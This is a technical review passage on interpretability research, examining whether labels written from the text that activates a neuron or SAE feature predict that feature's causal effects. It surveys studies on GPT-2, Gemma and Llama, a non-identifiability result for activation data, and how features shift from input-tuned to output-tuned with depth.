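*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still condenses its labels. Its system labels groups of neurons in attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which parts of a model influenced which others on a given prompt. It writes one description of the input tokens that drive a group and another of the output tokens the group promotes or suppresses, then scores each description by how well a language model can use it to predict the real influences. The system also helps with output descriptions, which people find harder to write. On eight groups chosen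 by hand, its input descriptions scored about as well as an expert's (an average of 0.774 against 0.779), but its output descriptions scored much better (0.812 against 0.648). The system had an advantage, since it could submit the best of 20 attempts.

A second language model then shortens each pair of descriptions to a label of a few words, which readers see first. "Dallas Texas" is easy to read, but readers can't tell whether these words are the trigger or the effect. "Ridiculous-to-introductory" includes both, but few readers could work out what it means. Arora and colleagues report scores only for the longer descriptions.

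## Whether labels made from activating text predict causal effects

Describing both what activates a feature and what effects it has takes far more work than describing only what activates it. The extra work is worthwhile only if labels written from activating text often give the wrong idea of a feature's effects. Researchers can test this by intervening on the features and checking whether the labels help predict the results.

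### Early labels for GPT-2 neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They tested separately whether the labels described what activates each neuron and whether they described its causal role.

To test whether labels describe what triggers a neuron, they treated each label as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the label describes and on nothing else. They drew 300 labels at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's own measure. To look for false predictions, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To look for omissions, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered it.

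On average, only 64% of the strings that fitted a label activated the neuron, and only 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted its label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. One labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959 but not on 2003. Pooling neurons with similar labels helped, but not because of the labels, since random neurons did almost as well. On F1 score (a combined measure of both kinds of error, where 1 is perfect), a simple classifier reached 0.73 with 16 similarly labelled neurons and 0.69 with 16 random ones.

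These were among the best labels by OpenAI's measure, so the measure must have missed something. It used ten passages per neuron, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random passages. If a share n of all passages contains it, the chance of this is

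1 − (1 − n)⁵

which is about 0.5% when one passage in a thousand contains "2001". Testing a label on text written to fit it, as Huang and colleagues did, exposes the error at once.

Their test of causal role uses an interchange intervention, which copies a neuron's activation from one run of the model into another. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. The researchers run it on "The year after 2000 is", note the neuron's activation, and put that value into the 2023 run. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for its answer, the answer should change to 2001. In symbols, the test is whether

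τ(M_a←z(b)) = τ(M(s))

where b is the prompt about 2023, s is the prompt about 2000, z is the activation of neuron a on s, and τ reads off the answer.

One neuron among thousands is unlikely to change an answer by itself, so the team also grouped neurons whose labels mention the same concept. The concepts were numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 labels. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense, and naming a country's capital. For each task, the team replaced the activations of the neurons with the highest-scoring labels for the concept, starting with the top 1% and increasing the share up to 100%, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

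On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did better than random choice, but they too did far worse than ranking neurons by how selectively they activated on the relevant words in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

The ranking that worked also used only what activates each neuron, so this result does not count against input-side evidence in general, though that ranking had the advantage of drawing on the test prompts themselves. The failure came from turning activations into phrases such as "numerical values related to quantity", and from the score used to decide which phrases to trust. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" is meant to include all Italian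 food. A label this vague yields few definite predictions about what triggers a neuron or what effects it has.

A failure in the intervention test is also weaker evidence than a success, because a neuron labelled "numbers" might affect how the model handles numbers in a task the team didn't try. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted, and they concluded that single neurons are probably the wrong unit for studying causal effects. The labels also came from one early method, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current labels for SAE features. SAE features activate more selectively than neurons, and newer methods test labels against near misses.

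### Two scores for two different labels

For SAE features in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between labels' fuzzing scores, which measure how well they describe what triggers a feature, and their intervention scores, which measure how well they describe the feature's effects.

However, the fuzzing score was for a label written from activating text, while the intervention score was for a different label, written from the results of amplification. The correlation therefore suggests that features with easily described triggers don't tend to have easily described effects. It doesn't show whether a label written from activating text predicts a feature's effect when that effect is clear. The finding also comes from one late layer, where features with complicated triggers and simple effects are probably more common than elsewhere.

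In a control by Paulo and colleagues, labels written for a trained SAE's features got higher intervention scores than the same kind of labels assigned to features at random. The score therefore depends on a feature's particular effect, and researchers could use it to grade a label written from activating text.

### One label, two tests

Gur-Arieh and colleagues graded the same labels on both the input side and the output side. In their input test, they give a language model a label and instruct it to write five sentences that should activate the feature, using the label's own words, and five neutral sentences that are completely unrelated. They then take the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the label passes if the average is higher for the activating sentences than for the neutral ones.

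This test is lenient on broad labels. "Animals" would pass for a feature that fires only on cats, as long as one of the five sentences mentions a cat. But the test is strict when an SAE feature stays at zero on all ten sentences, because the averages are then equal and the label fails. An uninformative label would therefore nearly always fail for a feature that rarely fires, but pass about half the time for a neuron that is active to some degree on almost any text. This makes input scores for neurons and SAE features hard to compare.

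In the output test, the model continues three openings, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens while the researchers clamp the feature at every position. They use two positive and two negative clamp values, each chosen to shift the model's next-token probabilities by one of two fixed amounts. This produces a set of 12 short texts. A language-model judge sees this set and two others of the same size, made by clamping random features, and uses the label to pick the set that came from the labeled feature. It would be right a third of the time by guessing.

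The team applied both tests to thousands of features from four models. They compared labels written from activating text with labels from vocabulary projection, which uses only the weights, and from token change, which uses clamped runs. They also had a model write one label from all three kinds of evidence. The percentages of labels that passed the input test were as follows:

| Features | Activating text | Vocabulary projection | Token change | All evidence |
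|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual-stream SAEs | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP SAEs | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAEs | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAEs | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 86.2 |
| GPT-2 small, residual-stream SAEs | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAEs | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 |

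On the output test, where guessing gives 33.3%, the same labels scored:

| Features | Activating text | Vocabulary projection | Token change | All evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual-stream SAEs | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP SAEs | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAEs | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAEs | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 |
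| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-2 small, residual-stream SAEs | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAEs | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.1 |

The 95% margins of error are at most 2.9 points. On the input test, labels from activating text beat both output-side methods in every group, in some cases by about 30 points. On the output test, output-side labels have a much smaller and less consistent advantage. It is at most 8.9 points, and it is absent or negligible for two of the seven groups, the residual-stream features of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small. The blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, concludes that output-side methods "consistently outperform" activating text on this test. That holds for Gemma-2 2B and for the Llama neurons, but vocabulary projection did worse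 than activating text for both kinds of Llama SAE feature.

The absolute scores matter more for someone who has only a trigger label. Suppose that a label either lets the judge recognise the right set or leaves it to guess evenly among the three. If k is the share of labels that allow recognition, the pass rate is

p = k + (1 − k)/3

For labels made from activating text, a pass rate of 49.2% then means that about 24% were informative about the effect. The share is 58% for Llama's residual-stream features, but only 5% for Llama's neurons and 3% for the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B. These estimates are rough, since some labels may lead the judge to the wrong set, but they show that the share depends heavily on the model and the kind of feature.

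The trigger labels for Llama's residual-stream features did worst on the input test and best on the output test, so many labels that failed to produce activating sentences still matched the steered text. A low input score therefore doesn't prove that a label will mislead about the feature's effect. One possible reason for the mismatch is that Llama's SAEs keep only the features with the strongest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. A sentence about the right topic might then fail to activate the feature, even though amplifying the feature makes the model write about that topic. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't investigate this.

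A better input score also doesn't guarantee a better prediction of effects. For the Llama neurons, the team also tested a more elaborate labeling method from the research group Transluce. It writes several candidate labels from activating text and keeps the one that best predicts activations. This raised the input score from 85.6% to 89.8%, but the output score only from 36.9% to 39.0%. Both output-side methods had higher output scores, at 45.8% and 43.8%. For these neurons, improving the trigger label seems an inefficient way to learn about effects.

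### What activating text adds to a combined label

The combined labels scored well on both the input and output tests, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues take as evidence for describing a feature from both sides. But these labels could do well on the output test just because they draw on two output-side methods, vocabulary projection and token change. The team also tested labels made from those two methods together, without activating text, and comparing them with the combined labels shows what the activating text contributed.

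For Gemma-2 2B's residual-stream features, the two output-side sources scored 63.0% on the output test together, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% separately. Adding activating text raised the score only to 64.9%. It raised the score by 2.1 points for the same model's MLP features and by 3.8 for Llama's residual-stream features, but lowered it by 2.5 for Llama's neurons and by 3.8 for GPT-2's MLP features. Activating text seems to contain a little information about effects that the token lists lack, but it can also make the labels worse at predicting those effects.

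Output-side evidence helped more with predicting what triggers a feature. When the label writer saw projected tokens as well as activating text, the input score for Gemma-2 2B's residual-stream features rose from 56.6% to 66.9%. The extra tokens may help the label writer choose the right level of generality, or they may only make the label longer and give the sentence writer more words to try, as the team suggests when discussing label formats. Joining the three separate labels, which gives the judge three descriptions to match, usually worked better on the output test than writing one label from all the evidence. The joined labels' output score was 66.9% for Gemma-2 2B's residual-stream features and 75.4% for Llama's.

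Labels that are only roughly right can also pass the output test, because the two wrong sets of text come from random features and a label needs only to be closer to the right set than to those. For the feature that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai", the label "tourism" would probably let the judge find text full of seaside resorts if the other sets concerned chemistry and football. Many trigger labels can therefore pass even if, as Liu and colleagues found, most features respond to one concept and promote another. Passing shows that a feature's trigger and effect are related, which may not be enough information for a person steering with the feature.

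### An audit with known features

In real models nobody knows the true features, so researchers can only compare one imperfect description with another. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, avoided this problem by training a tiny network to compress 32 known features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on those eight dimensions, and counted a known feature as recovered if some SAE feature's decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

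Geometric matches of this kind are a common way to evaluate SAEs. Bal tested them with ablation and steering and found that some were causally inert. In these matches, the SAE feature never fired when the known feature was present, so ablating it changed nothing. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matches were inert, compared with 17 of the 22 in a degraded one. The inert matches included some with a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1.

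An SAE feature can be used to steer with a known feature that it never detects. One cause is that when two known features rarely occur together, the network can save space by giving them opposite directions, such as A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0). Suppose an SAE feature has (1, 0) as both its encoder and its decoder direction. It fires on A with a score of 1, but not on B, because the ReLU turns its score of −1 into zero. Its decoder direction still matches B perfectly if one ignores the sign, and subtracting that direction from the activations adds B to them. Bal found five pairs that behaved this way. Another cause, in the degraded SAE, was that only a fixed number of SAE features could be active at once, and others displaced the matching one.

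This audit involved no text or labels, so it can't show how often a label written from activating text predicts an effect. It does show that input-side evidence can expose a mistake that the decoder direction doesn't. In the example, someone who identified the SAE feature by its decoder direction could wrongly name it "B", which they would never do if they looked at what activates it. The result counts against trusting a geometric match without checking both what activates the feature and what effect it has.

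The percentages also shouldn't be applied to language models. Bal describes them as calibration for an easy case, and they are based on 22 features. A small check on GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a published SAE, found only seven matches that met the same standard, and one of those was inert. In that SAE, a handful of features were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so the nearest match can be a poor guide to what a feature represents.

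### The reply from the input side

Defenders of trigger labels can point out that the output test is imprecise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves call it "fairly noisy". A feature might change a sentence's length or act mainly on later features, leaving nothing in 25 tokens that a judge could recognise. Even an accurate label would then do no better than chance. The low scores for MLP features, even with output-side labels, suggest that this happens often.

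Noise explains low scores better than it explains differences between methods, because it pulls every label's score towards one third, which would tend to shrink the output-side advantage. The language model judge also seems adequate, since it did better than three graduate students on the same task for 100 features. Six students also rated labels for 100 Gemma features by reading the evidence directly. They too rated trigger labels higher for describing what activates a feature and projection labels higher for describing its effects, although projection did slightly less well on effects than the team expected.

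The complaint that steering is unnatural is stronger. The clamp applies at every token, while an SAE feature normally fires on very few. Half of the texts in each set also come from negative clamps, and an SAE feature with a ReLU never has a negative activation in ordinary use. A label written from natural activations is therefore scored partly on states that the network never enters without steering. Token change has an advantage on this test because it also uses a clamp at every position, and labels from activating text have a similar advantage on the input test. Repeating the output test with stronger clamps on 800 Gemma features gave similar results, but the text became more degenerate. Effects can also vary with steering strength in ways that a pass rate doesn't show.

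Many labels made from activating text do predict causal effects. The labels for Llama's residual-stream features predicted effects about as well as labels from token change did. For Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge and addition features, the effects closely matched the labels. Success ranges from barely above chance to well above it, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that these labels fail to describe effects. However, a label's input score is not a good guide to how well it predicts effects.

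### A more decisive test

A fairer experiment would ablate the feature in passages where it fires naturally, so that the network stays closer to its ordinary state. The judge would see only which tokens gained or lost probability. If it saw the text that followed, it could succeed without any information about the feature, because a passage about business usually stays about business.

The wrong options should come from other features that fire on the same passages. The label "business competition" would then have to distinguish a feature that promotes words about war from one that promotes words about prices. If the wrong options came from random features, almost any label about business would be enough to identify the right one.

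The experiment would also need a ceiling, which could be set by writing a label from the feature's measured effects on one set of passages and testing it on another. If labels from activating text came close to that ceiling across several models and at most depths, separate output-side labels would improve predictions very little. If they stayed near chance while the ceiling was high, the case for labelling effects separately would be very strong. A low ceiling would mean that the features' effects are too weak, or vary too much between passages, for any short label to describe.

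## Whether activation data can determine a feature's effect at all

Labels made from the text that activates a feature often fail to predict the feature's effects. Better labels of the same kind could fix this only if records of the model's ordinary activity contained enough information to determine what the feature does. A small example shows how that information can be missing.

Suppose that a model's activation is just two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and that on every natural prompt the two are equal. Every natural activation then has the form (t, t), where t varies from prompt to prompt. Three different models could turn these numbers into an output as follows:

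| Output | On natural data | After adding 1 to h₁ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | t | t + 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | t | t | 0 |
| 3h₁ − 2h₂ | t | t + 3 | 3 |

Someone who records only natural activations and outputs can't tell the three models apart. The passages that activate h₁ most strongly are the same in each, and so is the correlation between h₁ and the output. A larger corpus doesn't help, because it only adds more points of the form (t, t).

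All three outputs can be written as h₁ + c(h₁ − h₂), with c equal to 0, −1 and 2. On natural data, h₁ and h₂ are equal, so the output is h₁ whatever c is. Adding 1 to h₁ with h₂ held fixed, however, changes the output by 1 + c. The effect of h₁ can therefore take any value, including a negative one, without changing the data. A single intervention or an inspection of the weights would determine the effect.

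### The general result

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. In the paper, H is a layer's activations on a prompt at every token position after the first, and F(H) is the output that the later layers compute from them. In the experiments, this output is the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit, Δ(H), to H. The edit is the same on every prompt in steering, but varies in ablation because it removes whatever activation the feature had.

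The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes as each number in H increases. Guo and colleagues define an edit's intervention attribution as

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

The attribution is calculated by multiplying the change in each number by its slope, adding the results, and averaging over prompts. It estimates the edit's effect by assuming that the slopes stay constant throughout the edit, so it is most accurate for small edits. In the example, the edit is (1, 0) and the gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2), so the attributions are 1, 0 and 3. These are exact because the models are linear.

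Now let V be the set of directions in which natural activations differ from one another, including all combinations of those directions. In the example, V contains only multiples of (1, 1). Take any direction ζ at right angles to V and any natural activation x₁, and define a new model:

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁)

On natural data x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and the two models give identical outputs. But the attribution of the edit under the new model is

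α(Δ) + ūᵀζ

where ū is the average edit. If ū lies even partly outside V, some choice of ζ will make this any number one likes. The actual effect of a full-sized intervention shifts by the same amount. No statistic computed from natural activations and outputs can therefore determine the size of the effect, or even its sign.

Some of the assumptions are technical: F must be smooth and must not grow too fast, the edits and gradients must have finite average squares, and the intervention must preserve what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Two others matter more. The first is that F_ζ counts as a possible model. Training might never produce such a network, and a researcher who knew enough about trained transformers could perhaps rule it out, but that knowledge would have to come from somewhere other than the activation data.

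The other is that the average edit lies partly outside V. Guo and colleagues checked this in groups of prompts that share a task, an answer and a length. In all four models they studied, more than 99.9% of the typical steering edit, measured by its length, lay outside the directions seen in the group. This was almost bound to happen, because a group has at most 11 prompts, whose differences span at most ten directions in a space of thousands. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that activations across all possible prompts may vary in many more directions. If they varied in every direction, V would be the whole space and the construction would fail. Unlimited data could then in principle reveal the effects of small edits, but only through a full account of how the output varies across thousands of dimensions, which is far more than a correlation for one feature provides.

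### Why a probe's prediction goes wrong

In practice, people often treat an association as a prediction. The simplest way to do this is with a linear probe, which fits a straight line relating the output to a feature's score. The probe-implied change, ρ(Δ), is the slope of that line times the average change that the edit makes to the score. Guo and colleagues show that its error splits exactly into three terms:

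ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The Stein residual can arise when the output is a curved function of the activation. Suppose the activation x is −1 or 1, equally often, and the output is x³. The probe fits a line through the two points, which has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. The probe therefore predicts a third of the effect of a small increase. The residual is zero if the output is linear or if the activations follow a normal distribution.

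An omitted variable changes with the feature in natural data but stays fixed when the feature is edited. For example, in the model that outputs h₂, a probe on h₁ has a slope of 1 because h₁ and h₂ rise together, but changing h₁ alone doesn't affect the output. In a language model, the omitted variable might be another feature, or the same feature at another token. Guo and colleagues' main probe uses only the last token of the prompt, so if a feature fires only on earlier tokens, the probe predicts that ablating it will have no effect.

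The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation, where the size of the edit varies between prompts. Suppose that x is 0 or 2, equally often, and the output is x²/4. The line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) has a slope of 0.5 and the average activation is 1, so the probe predicts that ablation will lower the output by 0.5. The attribution is −1, which is the average of 0 when x is 0, where there is nothing to remove, and −2 when x is 2, where the edit is −2 and the slope is 1. The two estimates differ because the probe doesn't account for the largest edits falling where the output is most sensitive.

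In this last example, the attribution also overstates the feature's effect, because the slope flattens as x falls towards zero. Ablating the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest, so the true average effect is −0.5, as the probe predicted.

### Decoding weights and the patterns a signal produces

Neuroimaging researchers had encountered a problem similar to the omitted-variable problem years earlier. They train classifiers to decode what a person is doing or perceiving from many channels of brain data. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows why a channel with a large weight does not necessarily carry the signal.

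Suppose one channel records a signal plus interference from the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and another records only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. The best decoder for the signal computes x₁ − x₂, so its weights are (1, −1). The channel with no signal gets a weight of the same size as the channel that has it. Haufe and colleagues call such weights a filter. They call the way the signal shows up in the channels a pattern, which here is (1, 0).

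In another of their examples, the best classifier even gives a channel that is useless on its own twice as much weight as the informative channel. This cancels noise that the channels share and raises the correlation with the correct class from 0.83 to 0.92.

For a single signal, one can recover the pattern a from the filter w, up to scale, by

a ∝ Σₓw

where Σₓ is the table of variances and covariances of the channels. If the signal and the heartbeat are independent and each has a variance of 1, the rows of Σₓ are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), as it should. Filter and pattern have the same direction when the channels are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say hardly ever happens in real brain data.

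An SAE's encoder direction is a filter in this sense. In the earlier example, the second number in the encoder direction (1, −0.75) was negative only to cancel a feature that overlapped with the one being detected. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Haufe and colleagues to support treating decoder directions as the learned features.

A pattern describes where a signal appears, but that doesn't establish an effect either, because a signal can appear where nothing downstream depends on it. Haufe and colleagues introduce the problem with a surgeon who must decide where to cut without damaging a brain function. A pattern would help the surgeon rule out channels that merely cancel noise, but the remaining channels may still have little effect. Activity in monkeys' lateral intraparietal area predicted their choices well in a task where silencing that area had little effect. *Causal interpretation rules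 for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) finds that causal conclusions depend on the experimental setting as well as on whether a model predicts brain activity or decodes it.

### The size of the gap in language models

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included naming capital cities, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They chose candidate features with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how important a feature's activations are for predicting the output.

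Gemma-2 9B gave the answer "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first for the task raised this only to 35.3%. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although the edit was a quarter as large. In Guo and colleagues' standardised log-probability units, gradients predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201. The case is only an illustration, because they picked it after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to have beaten FDFI on the task.

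The main results cover hundreds of pairs of features and tasks. In the table below, the first column of figures concerns steering, and the other two give the share of single-feature ablations for which each method predicted the right sign:

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's slope (median) | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
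| Gemma-2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe's slope was typically about 20 to 35 times the attribution. For features chosen for having the steepest slopes, it was 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step.

Slopes estimated from so few prompts are noisy, and noise alone could make many of them too steep. So Guo and colleagues simulated the ratios expected if each true slope equalled the attribution. None of 20,000 simulations for any model gave a median ratio as low as the observed one. The gap is therefore real in aggregate, although it was statistically significant for only 227 of the 756 individual pairs that FDFI selected.

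The probe's sign scores look worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. Many SAE features never fire on the last token, so this probe often predicts no change when there is one. Its low scores reflect the restriction to the last token more than any tendency to get the direction backwards. Probes that average over all token positions almost never have this problem, but their sign differed from the attribution's in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average, and they still overstated the attribution's size several times over.

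Gradients predicted the sign of an ablation's effect more reliably than its size. Predicted and actual effects had an average correlation of 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models.

For small steering steps, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly, but this is a weak test because the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of one percent. Guo and colleagues also tried larger, more informative steps of up to ten standard deviations of a feature's score. At ten standard deviations, the predicted sign was still right for 712 of the 756 pairs. When they added or subtracted as much as the feature's highest observed activation, the predicted sign was right for 95% to 98% of pairs, compared with 65% to 83% for the probe. The size of the effect differed from the prediction by more than half in 4% to 24% of cases.

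At five times the highest activation, the share of such errors rose to 65–74%, though the attribution was still nearly always closer than the probe. Templeton and colleagues clamped several features at five or ten times the maximum, so a gradient taken at the unedited activation may not reliably predict the effects in demonstrations like theirs.

### What someone with the model can do

The theorem limits what anyone can prove from activation data alone. It would be a serious obstacle for someone who had only a log of activations and outputs, but most people who study features can run the model. With its weights, they can calculate attributions for every feature in the SAE using one backward pass per prompt, the same computation that supplies gradients during training. Guo and colleagues needed at most about two GPU-hours for each model and analysis.

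Their definition also requires people to specify the intervention. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the features behind an AI assistant's personas, points out that ablating a feature understates its role when other features carry the same information, and that steering avoids this problem because it adds to the signal. A feature can therefore have a small attribution for ablation and a large one for steering, and both can be correct.

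An attribution is also a number for one chosen output, such as the log-probability of "Turkish", and doesn't describe a feature's effect in words. Describing the effect would require the same kind of derivative for many possible outputs. The Jacobian lens provides roughly this for every token in the vocabulary.

### Discovery scores and prose labels

Guo and colleagues tested numerical scores, not prose labels, so their error rates can't be applied to labels such as "tourism" or "business competition". But the theorem applies to the evidence behind those labels. If two models agree on all natural data, a feature has the same activating examples in both. A language model shown those examples would have no basis for labelling the feature differently in each model, even if the feature had opposite effects in the two models.

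Prose labels have an advantage over a correlation because their readers know a lot about language and can often guess a feature's effect from what activates it, as with Bricken and colleagues' feature for "the" in mathematical prose. Such a guess combines activation data with an assumption about what training produces, and it may well be right.

Jørgensen and Hansen provide some evidence that the assumption is useful. They matched SAE features in Gemma 2 to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, based on how often each feature fired in posts with a given tag. Their full method also checks each feature's influence on the output, but they report that even the features chosen without that check were "surprisingly causal" of their labels. Better labels of this kind could therefore predict effects more often, as long as trained models keep behaving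 as readers expect.

Bricken and colleagues' two features for "pone" activate almost identically but differ in their small effects on thousands of tokens, which is about as close as real models come to the (t, t) example. Someone reading the activating text could have guessed that both features promote the full stop that usually comes next, but had no way to guess their other effects.

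## Whether features change from input-tuned to output-tuned with depth

A feature's depth in the network may affect how easily a reader can guess its effect from its trigger. A common view is that early layers hold detectors, which respond to particular words or phrases, and late layers hold features that drive the output. If so, people should label early features by what activates them and late features by which outputs they promote.

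The architecture makes some version of this shift from input-tuned to output-tuned features likely, because the residual stream starts as a vector for the current token and ends as a vector used to predict the next one. Very little computation comes before a first-layer feature or after a last-layer one. It is less clear whether the features themselves change with depth, or whether it only becomes easier to describe their effects on the output than the inputs that activate them.

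### Early studies of neurons

The view that features change from input-tuned to output-tuned with depth goes back to studies of single neurons. By 2022, researchers looking through models of 16 to 64 layers had found early neurons that join tokens into words, such as one that fires on "ing" at the end of "Trending". Some late neurons instead split words into tokens. One fires on "st" and promotes "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers". In the middle layers they found more abstract neurons, including one that fires on numbers only when they count people. These were impressions from a preliminary search.

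Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted the token detectors in the first half of each model in the OPT family. A neuron qualified if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. They found 5,351 token detectors in the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

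Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, also examined the output side, using vocabulary projection. They call a neuron a prediction neuron if it raises the logits of a small, coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leaves most others almost unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set. In five copies of GPT2-medium trained from different random weights, prediction neurons became more common after the middle layers, and suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. Five models from the Pythia family showed much the same pattern.

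The team also looked for universal neurons, which fire on the same inputs as some neuron in each of the other copies. In one copy, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met the team's threshold. The most common kind fires on a single word or piece of a word, and most of these are in the first two layers. Nearly all the universal neurons in later layers promote or suppress particular sets of tokens. But neurons for grammatical features such as plurals and negation appeared throughout the network.

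In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, although interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. From these and other experiments, they proposed four stages of processing. The model first joins tokens into words and names, then builds features from the context, turns those features into predictions from about halfway through its layers, and finally sharpens the predictions by suppressing alternatives. They warn that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap.

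Later studies support parts of this picture. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found that Llama2-7B joins English word pieces in layer 1, where attention brings in a signal from the earlier pieces and the MLP combines it with the current one. Gerstner and Schütze found that in all 12 models they studied, a typical early-layer neuron adds more of what it detects, while a typical late-layer neuron reduces it.

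### Neurons that don't fit

Many of Voita and colleagues' token detectors also have clear effects on the output. A neuron in layer 5 of the largest model detects "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of the detectors write in a direction that points away from the tokens that trigger them. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model removes the current token's identity as it predicts the next token.

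Other early neurons act on attention. Gurnee and colleagues describe one in layer 4 of GPT2-medium that makes an attention head in the next layer attend to the marker at the start of the text. The head gets almost no information from that marker, so the neuron in effect turns the head off. When the team removed the neuron's contribution, the head attended less to the marker and produced a larger output. Although the neuron is early, it is most usefully explained by its effect.

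Some late neurons are also hard to describe by the tokens they promote. One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium has direct effects on the logits that vary less than those of any other neuron in the model, so a list of the tokens it promotes would be meaningless. It works through the rescaling before the output. When Gurnee and colleagues set it to high values, the model became less certain of its prediction, but the rank of the correct token barely changed.

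What activates a late neuron can also be informative. Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token actually belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, and help the model avoid overconfidence. Someone who knew only that a neuron suppresses years might instead expect it to fire where a year would be out of place.

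Early neurons can also strongly affect the final prediction. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating universal neurons changes the model's predictions much more than ablating other neurons, and suggests that universal neurons in early layers are especially important. This is evidence against the view that early neurons are passive detectors, but it does not show that each one has a recognisable effect on the output. When Lad and colleagues removed the first layer, the model became very uncertain and did not settle on any particular word, so a neuron can be essential in this way without promoting any recognisable output.

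### An input score and an output score

Arad and colleagues tested the claim on SAE features. Their study also concerns how to choose features for steering, but it includes measurements from every layer of two models. For each feature, they first use vocabulary projection to list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction favours most. Call this list ℓ. They then collect between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each where it fires most strongly. If T is the collection of those tokens, the input score is

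S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

For example, if 37 of 45 such tokens are on the feature's list, its input score is 0.82. Arad and colleagues call a feature with a high input score an input feature.

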